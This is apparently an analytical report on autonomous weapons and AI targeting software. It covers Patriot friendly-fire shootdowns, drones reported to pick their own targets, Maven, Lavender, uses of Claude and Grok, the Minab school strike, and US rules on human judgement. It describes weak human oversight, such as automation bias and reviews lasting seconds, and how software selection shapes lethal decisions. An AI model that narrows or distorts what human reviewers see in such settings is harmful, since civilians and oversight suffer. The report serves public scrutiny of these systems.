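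Even so, Anthropic, which had private investors and civilian customers, did not give in. Lin's order protected it from the widest measures from late March, so nobody knows how it would have fared under all of them for a year. The government also still wanted its products, which made the company hard to blacklist. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A start-up whose main customer is the Pentagon would have had neither the money to fight nor a product the government could not buy elsewhere.

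It is less clear whether fear led the other developers to sign. Three days before he announced the label, Hegseth said that they had raised no objections, so at least some of them probably accepted the terms because they wanted the business or agreed with the policy. The label may have more effect on the next negotiation. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a developer that finds its model unreliable for some military task will have to consider the risk of punishment before writing that limitation into a contract.

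## What autonomous weapons in service decide for themselves

Weapons that already choose their own targets run much simpler software than the models in the Anthropic dispute. Some of it descends from 1970s missile defence, and some runs on a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The best-documented examples are missile defences. More recently, officials and manufacturers have described small drones that find trucks, soldiers or fuel tanks without an operator.

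The table shows how strong the evidence is that each weapon has attacked a target no person selected. "Documented" means official reviews or people with direct knowledge establish that this happened. "Reported" means officials, makers or journalists say it happened, but the public evidence allows another explanation. "Advertised" means a maker or a military describes the ability without citing a particular attack. Each row describes the weapon in its most automatic mode.

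| Weapon | Software decides | A person decides | Area and time | Learns in the field? | Can a person stop it? | Autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx (ship's gun) | Which incoming object to shoot, and when | When to switch on automatic mode | About a mile; seconds | No | Yes, by ceasing fire | Documented |
| Aegis (ship defence) | Which objects meet preset rules, and when to fire | The rules and the mode, beforehand | Over 100 miles; minutes | No | Yes | Advertised |
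| Patriot (ground defence) | What an object is, and when to fire | The mode, and whether launchers are ready | Tens of miles; minutes | No | Yes, even after launch | Documented |
| Harpy (hunts radars) | Which matching radar to hit | The region and kinds of radar, before launch | A chosen region; up to nine hours | No | Not in the original version | Advertised |
| Drones with terminal guidance | How to steer the last stretch | The target, shortly before impact | Up to about a mile; seconds | No sign of it | Only while the link works | None: a person selects |
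| Molniya, V2U and Hornet drones | Reportedly, which object to hit | The route or area, and kinds of target | Up to 100 miles from launch for the Hornet; search area unknown | No sign of it | Hornet, while linked; the others, apparently not | Reported |
| Kargu-2 (loitering munition) | Disputed | At least the launch and the area | A few miles; under an hour | No sign of it | Yes, while linked | Reported |
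| Coordinating drone groups | Which drone strikes, and when | The target or the area | One target area; minutes | No sign of it | Unclear | Reported |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Flying, and keeping position | Whether to fire | Test ranges; hours | No: engineers update it between flights | Yes, by radio | None: still on test |

Developers train recognition software before they install it, and they send out new versions when it stops working. The Congressional Research Service notes that if machine learning changed how an American weapon operates, Directive 3000.09 would require retesting. That makes it impractical for US weapons to learn during a battle.

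### Ship and ground defences

Phalanx is an operator-supervised gun that defends a ship at close range. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The gun was working more or less as intended when it fired at the strips, because decoys are supposed to look like targets on radar. Four of its rounds hit the Missouri.

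Aegis, which defends American cruisers and destroyers, covers a far larger area, and its crew can choose how much it does automatically. In the most automatic setting, it fires at anything that meets rules the captain has approved, unless someone stops it. Usually people decide when to fire, as in July 1988, when the captain of USS Vincennes gave permission to shoot at an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. He relied largely on information from the ship's displays and crew. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, uses the disaster as an example of flawed software development.

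Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator intervenes. The operator can abort a missile in flight in both modes. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described Patriot as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

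In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains why the override is weaker than it sounds. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where a crew can influence what the system does. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it can mistake many more aircraft for missiles.

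When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed this in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting Iraq's Scud missiles left no time for a person to manage each step. The Army was so pleased with the results that it came to rely on the mode. Hawley warned against this in 1992, but Army trainers and developers ignored him.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

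During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

The crews had little to check these labels against. Their screens showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so a misclassified jet would have looked like a missile. Patriot also sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but the Defense Science Board found this identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries got little information from other radars and aircraft, and some had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters.

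After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before anything fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. This meant that bringing a launcher to ready could also fire it. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, the battalion's tactical director, who wanted only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The first launcher to become ready fired automatically, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

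An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that supports his view. According to the briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

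The Patriot's error rate depends on whether one counts its chances to fire or its actual engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had seen every sortie once, there would have been roughly 2.5 million chances to shoot down a friendly aircraft. It happened twice, which is less than one error per million chances. But the batteries engaged only 11 supposed missiles, and two of those engagements destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Both figures are fair, because when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a weapon can make almost no mistakes per object it sees and still be wrong alarmingly often when it fires.

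The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence, its main job, a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and almost certainly succeeded every time. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. By the end of 2004 the Army had reported changes to hardware, software and tactics.

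The Army's head of air defence artillery, Major General Michael Vane, also asked researchers to study what he called "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley, who took part in the Army's review, was dissatisfied with the response. In 2017 he wrote that the Army still did not fully understand how Patriot's surroundings differed from those Safeguard was built for.

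### Radar hunters and terminal guidance

The Harpy searches for much longer than any of these defences, but its target is much easier to recognise, because matching a radar signal is simpler than telling an army lorry from a farmer's. However, it cannot detect whether the enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital, and a nine-hour search gives the enemy plenty of time to do so. To address this risk, the Pentagon's rules require an American weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request instructions from an operator.

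Far less can go wrong with terminal guidance, because the pilot picks the target moments before it starts. The Bumblebee, a Ukrainian drone that uses terminal guidance, can complete an attack after losing all contact with its operator, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article.

The software can still influence the pilot's choice. *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), quotes an enthusiastic description of AI that spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it before the person watching has seen anything. Under the Pentagon's definition, a pilot who accepts that square has selected the target, even though the software found it. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a Ukrainian news report published by UNN in September 2026, concludes that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

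### Drones reported to choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The strike is probably the best-documented recent case of a drone choosing what to hit. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators.

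The drones were Molniyas, a cheap Russian attack drone, and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none sent radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside. Ukrainian officials said the minicomputer in the drone that hit the station was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They also examined the code, which they said showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

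The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end. They do not show that it chose a target, since a cruise missile can also fly to a stored location without a radio link. The important evidence is the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people.

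Even if all this is right, the drone may not have been "fully autonomous". Investigators believe that an operator programmed it to fly to a specific place, such as the petrol station, and that the software then picked out something there, such as propane tanks. The public evidence does not show how specific the operator's choice was. If the operator chose the station itself, the software chose only where on the target to hit, and the Pentagon would probably call the drone semi-autonomous. It was an autonomous weapon if the operator instead chose a district and a list of object types.

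Examining more wreckage might show what these drones decide for themselves. Ukrainian crews shot down AI-equipped Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia for the first time that month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). But an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said these drones carry a circuit that sets off an explosion when someone opens the top cover.

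A minicomputer found in a drone does not by itself show that the drone chooses its own targets. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson in a long-range Geran-2 drone and thought it could allow target recognition and terminal guidance. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports a Ukrainian official's claim that another version, the MS001, identifies targets on its own. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the module to students and start-ups for civilian uses and does not supply it to Russia. A module found in a wreck could have been processing video or matching terrain instead of choosing a target. The V2U is a stronger case because it also seems to have had no parts for operator control.

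The clearest claim on the Ukrainian side comes from a drone manufacturer, which says that in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports the claim, citing New Scientist, and describes the test as a one-off. The attack would clearly be autonomous, but the public evidence for it is the word of a company that sells drones.

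Ukraine uses the Hornet, a $6,000 drone from an American company financed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, much more regularly. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, examined 13 videos of Hornet strikes and found that nine took place more than 80 kilometres behind the front. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet can select a truck or armoured vehicle without contact with its pilot, but that the precise role of AI remains unclear.

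The videos show a red square appearing around a truck before the drone dives, which would look the same whether or not a pilot had approved the target. Russian technicians found antennas in the wings, and a Russian blogger described a control signal hidden among civilian Wi-Fi traffic, so pilots may approve many of the strikes. The developer declined to discuss the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer questions about it.

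Both countries are still testing autonomous weapons. Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were using occupied Crimea to test AI that selects targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths there.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many news stories in 2021 reported that an autonomous drone had hunted people for the first time. They relied on one paragraph in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo there. The paragraph concerns a 2020 offensive by forces allied with the Turkish-backed Tripoli government against Khalifa Haftar's forces.

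The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

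The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, remotely piloted aircraft carried out any given attack. The sentence about the data connection describes how the weapons were set up and what they could do, but not a drone using that ability in a particular attack. The passage gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 strike. The "significant casualties" it mentions soon afterwards were losses among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also points out that the panel never says for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

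The sourcing is also hard to check. The panel supports its whole account of how the war changed with a single footnote, which lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media. The panel does not say which of these supports the claim about autonomy.

The manufacturer's statements don't help much either. STM had advertised the Kargu as a drone that uses machine learning to select and engage targets and can work in groups of 20, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. After the UN report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the report and an obvious reason to play it down afterwards.

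The word "find" matters because the Kargu-2 would be an autonomous weapon only if it searched for targets itself. A Bumblebee that has locked on to a truck also needs no data connection, but it is semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the truck. The panel clearly thought the Kargu-2 could search for its own targets. That is reasonable evidence about the weapon's abilities but weak evidence that it ever selected a person and attacked.

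### Drone groups and uncrewed aircraft

Some Ukrainian drones divide up an attack among themselves. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes software that decides when each bomber will act, based on its distance to the target, remaining battery power and munitions. The group keeps attacking until it recognises that it has destroyed the target.

Deciding how to carry out an attack is a different ability from choosing targets. If a soldier has selected a bunker, letting software decide which of three drones bombs it first changes little about the human decision. An instruction to continue until the target is destroyed matters more, because the software must then decide when to stop. It might keep bombing a wrecked vehicle while medics reach the crew.

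The US Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft are larger and more capable, but nobody has used them in combat. Two prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Their software flies the aircraft and is meant to keep it in position beside a crewed fighter, and the Air Force says a person will decide whether to fire. In 2023, machine-learning software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a human pilot, with safety pilots on board. Those flights showed that software can manoeuvre a fighter at close quarters, but not that it can tell which aircraft should be shot down, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

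### Planning, supplies and command

A Harpy searches a set region for signals on a list, and it cannot decide that a railway would be a better target than a radar. The software in a Molniya or Hornet seems to have little more than a route and some kinds of object to recognise. None of these weapons can set itself a new objective and work out the steps to reach it, abilities that the strongest fears about autonomous weapons assume.

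These weapons also need people before every attack. Crews launch the Hornet from a catapult, and it destroys itself when it hits something. A Patriot battery that has fired all its missiles cannot fire again until soldiers reload it, and it needs fuel and repairs.

No weapon in the table commands an army, either. Patriot's automatic mode can fire a battery's launchers, but it cannot order another battalion to move or a factory to send more missiles. A software fault shared by 100,000 drones could do terrible damage, but each drone would malfunction separately, with no plan coordinating them.

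Armed forces could add some of these missing abilities by connecting weapons to other software. A general-purpose model can already draw up plans, and the kind of software sought in the Pentagon's swarm contest could send them to many drones at once.

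## What targeting and planning software decides

The Maven Smart System cannot fire a weapon, but it can largely determine which buildings a bomber hits. An officer can reject any proposed target on its list, but cannot easily tell what the software left off the list, or whether it holds a report that casts doubt on a target but did not display it. This is control by selection, in which a person makes the final decision but sees only the options the software presents.

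Commanders have always chosen targets from lists that somebody else drew up. When a staff officer draws up the list, the commander can ask why a building is on it. Different officers also make different mistakes, whereas a fault in shared software can affect every list it produces. How much control the software has depends on whether people can still search the underlying data themselves and have time to do so.

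### From data to a strike

Maven starts by collecting data. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

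Image-recognition software then draws a yellow box around each possible target it finds. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. If the software misses a missile launcher, there is a fair chance that no person will ever look at that part of the picture. Maxar, a satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can ask for targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. People choose the criteria, but the ranking determines which targets they look at first and, on a busy day, which ones they never reach.

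Maven also suggests which aircraft or other forces could strike a target and compares them by distance, fuel and time. Operators approve or reject targets on a screen called Target Workbench, put them in order and send instructions directly to weapons systems, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's software can make every connection between sensor and weapon once a person has approved the target. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

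Pentagon officials do not treat Maven as a weapon, which keeps it outside Directive 3000.09. Some of the people who know it best disagree. One four-star general has called it "absolutely a weapons system", and Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawk missiles, thinks soldiers should train on it as they would on a weapon, according to Hvylya. Operators of older automated weapons spent weeks learning how those systems fail, which seems a sensible standard for Maven too.

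### How fast it has grown

Palantir's Maven contract had a spending ceiling of $480 million in 2024, according to 3DTested. By March 2026, Air Force Times put the contract at $1.3 billion. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September.

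Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven now also handles supply and budget data and has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Replacing them saves a lot of work, but it also removes screens on which an officer might have noticed something Maven missed.

Nearly all the claims about speed come from the Pentagon, Palantir or people who worked on the project. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The quoted passage gives no error rate for either team. An unnamed intelligence official said that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Hvylya's figures of 100 targets a day before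 and 5,000 after show the same fiftyfold increase, so they may well repeat the official's claim.

In the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley credits Maven with helping to make this possible. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command had been compiling target lists for decades, so the count does not show how many of the targets software found.

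The count also doesn't measure success. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, but the war continued. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can rank targets, but people still have to work out whether destroying them would achieve anything.

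### How long a reviewer has

In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift. Each reviewer has 100 proposals to check, which leaves 4.8 minutes for each one without a break. That may be enough time to compare two photographs, but not to find out who works in a building. If one proposal in ten needs an hour's work, those ten alone take ten hours, which is longer than the shift. Giving every proposal half an hour would take 63 reviewers.

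These numbers are not an estimate for Iran, because the Pentagon has not said how many reviewers it had there and people had vetted many targets before the war. An army can also save time by having software pick out the doubtful cases for closer review, but then the software decides which targets get that review.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israeli intelligence officers have described much shorter reviews in Gaza. Yuval Abraham interviewed six of them for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said that Lavender, an AI system, flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians as likely members of armed groups and marked their homes as possible targets for air strikes. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army relied on it almost completely and did not require officers to check thoroughly why it had flagged someone.

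One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, though the officer's 20 seconds may not have been typical. The army knew that the system made errors in roughly 10 per cent of cases, according to the passage reproduced in Longreads (2024). That error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though this is not a count of people killed.

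Lavender marks people as targets, and an earlier system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings. +972 reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a marked man returned home, often to his family. The timing of such an alert can determine who else is killed in a strike on him.

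The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said that analysts examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree and that the important question is what happens after the system produces its initial results. It argues that the lists could be a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if enough analysts checked each name.

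Six officers with first-hand experience gave accounts that are good evidence that some reviews were perfunctory, even though the officers spoke anonymously. Their accounts are weaker evidence of how the whole army worked for the rest of the war. The military could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how long reviews took and how many names analysts rejected.

### General-purpose models in American operations

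The best evidence that the US military has used a general-purpose model in the war with Iran comes from a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses Elon Musk's AI company xAI of running gas turbines without permits. In a sworn statement in the case, Stanley said that the military is using xAI's model, Grok, within Project Maven, according to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reports that the Justice Department also told the court that the military had used Grok in the Iran operation.

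The government was asking the court not to cut off Grok's power supply, so it had a reason to make the model sound important. Stanley also said that Maven had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but that figure covers Maven as a whole and does not show what Grok contributed.

Claude's presence in Maven is also well established. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's models have supplied Maven's language functions. Claude's role in Iran is less certain, because the accounts come from news reports citing unnamed people. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create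 targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

These descriptions are compatible, since a model that summarises reports can help an officer identify a target without proposing one. The Decoder makes a stronger claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this probably credits Claude with the whole system's output. Defense One (2026) corrects a similar impression, noting that Claude is only one part of Maven.

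Summarising can still influence who gets attacked. If a model condenses 40 pages about a building into one paragraph and omits the clinic on the ground floor, the officer may approve a strike they would have rejected after reading the full file.

News reports also say that the military used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but they do not establish what Claude did. The Pentagon offers Gemini and tools from OpenAI and xAI on GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, but their availability there is not evidence that they helped choose targets.

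### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. By June the United States had not formally admitted causing the deaths, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

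The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. Officers had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. A fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

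Later reports described earlier chances to catch the error. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody acted on the note because military computer systems did not share it. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, including alerts built into the targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

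Bloomberg then reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the school strike, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays the findings, but its headline overstates them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

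These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software that ranks entries in a target database can recommend a school that the database lists as a naval building, without misreading any images. There is little support for the idea that AI mistook a playground for a base. More plausibly, Maven passed on an old human error, and officers trusted the result or had too little time to check it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument. But the evidence comes largely from unnamed officials, and according to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

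The same kind of error killed three people in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency.

### Whether such software could spare civilians

Supporters of targeting software think more of it could have saved the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed it. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that after the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes so that Maven flags inconsistent intelligence and helps analysts spot civilian use of a building. Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases.

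Software can read far more reports than any team of analysts, which frees the hours they used to spend gathering data. If analysts use those hours to check targets, fewer civilians should die, but commanders can also use them to strike more targets. Suppose an air force hits 100 targets a day and 10 per cent are mistakes. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of strikes to 1,000 a day, mistakes rise from 10 a day to 50, even though the air force could truthfully report that its strikes had become more accurate.

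It is also unclear whether the error rate has fallen. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish version of a Military Times article. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have probably improved the software since. They also compare the software with people working alone, whereas supporters claim that people using the software do better than people without it.

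To test that claim, a military would need to compare similar targets that analysts developed with and without the software. For each group, it would record how long reviewers spent, how many proposals they rejected and, after the strikes, how many targets were wrong and how many civilians died. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them.

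In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson argues for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Auditing only such cases would help explain individual disasters, but investigators would need a random sample of all strikes, including those nobody has complained about, to establish an error rate.

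## Rules on human judgement and whether people exercise it

American policy, under Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Officials sometimes describe it as if it did. In June 2026 a Pentagon official claimed that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If that were true, the Directive would not need a category for weapons that select their own targets. Lawfare describes a widespread mistaken belief, inside and outside the Pentagon, that the Directive bans certain kinds of weapon.

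### Three standards

"A human in the loop" means a person selects or approves every target. It is the easiest standard to check, but it doesn't require the person to spend a minimum amount of time thinking about the decision.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" allows a person to make the decisions before an attack, for example by choosing the weapon and the area and hours in which it may attack. Human Rights Watch objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 text explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is meant to allow for differences between weapons, since a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city, but it also makes the rule very hard to break.

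Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Human Rights Watch favours "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An officer who thinks carefully before launching a drone that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but has little control afterwards. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however well they are supervised.

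The United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international talks, and the 2023 revision deleted several uses of it. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement.

The table applies the three standards to weapons and software already described. Human Rights Watch's proposals do not name particular weapons, so the last column is an interpretation of their wording.

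| Weapon or software | Human in the loop | Appropriate judgement (Directive 3000.09) | Meaningful control (Human Rights Watch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance, after a pilot picks the target | Allowed | Allowed, normally without senior review | Probably allowed |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, against missiles | Forbidden | Allowed without senior review | Probably allowed |
| Harpy, searching for radars for hours | Forbidden | Allowed after senior review | Probably forbidden, unless operators tightly limit area and time |
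| Drone that searches a district for soldiers | Forbidden | Allowed after senior review | Forbidden |
| List of names that an officer approves at 20 seconds each | Allowed | Not covered, unless the software is part of a weapon | Not covered by a rule on weapons |

The strictest-sounding standard would ban a gun that protects sailors from missiles and permit the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described in Gaza.

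### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Suppose the Army wants its tank-recognising drone to search a valley and attack any tank it finds, without a pilot approving the target. The drone would then be an autonomous weapon, so the Directive would require two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Each would need approval from the Pentagon's policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior official for research or purchasing.

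The Army could build and test prototypes before the first review, because the Directive does not cover early science and technology work. After approval, the Army would need another review if it substantially changed the drone's algorithms, its targets or the places where it operates.

Semi-autonomous weapons generally need no senior review. Neither do operator-supervised defences such as Patriot when they protect a base or ship from sudden or massed attacks and fire at equipment instead of people. The 2023 text widened these exemptions, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*.

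First, the supervisor of an exempt defence no longer has to be in the same place as the weapon. If the network fails, the weapon may still fire while the supervisor cannot see what is happening and nobody on site can intervene. That could save a base whose communications the enemy has jammed, but it could also lead to accidents like those involving Patriot in 2003.

Second, the text exempts from review operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". A supply robot could carry an autonomous cannon for self-defence and fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them. The tanks would count as equipment even though they have crews inside. The Army might therefore be able to avoid a review by putting its tank-recognition software on an escort gun.

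The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review requirements "in cases of urgent military need". Some power to waive them is reasonable, because a review could take longer than a battle, but a long war can make almost any weapon seem urgent.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons, and Lawfare found no evidence that the position had changed. Outsiders therefore have no example of a review that stopped or improved a weapon. The Pentagon may still have followed its own rule, since most of its weapons were semi-autonomous, exempt or experimental.

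The 2023 revision probably made autonomous weapons easier to develop. It added a flowchart and a working group to advise officials. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said that under the old text it wasn't clear whom a programme manager should approach. Human Rights Watch also notes that the old testing rules required procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the new ones require "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times.

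### The rewrite due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. Searches in early December found no revised text, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may have issued a revision without publicising it. The 2023 text is still the latest public version.

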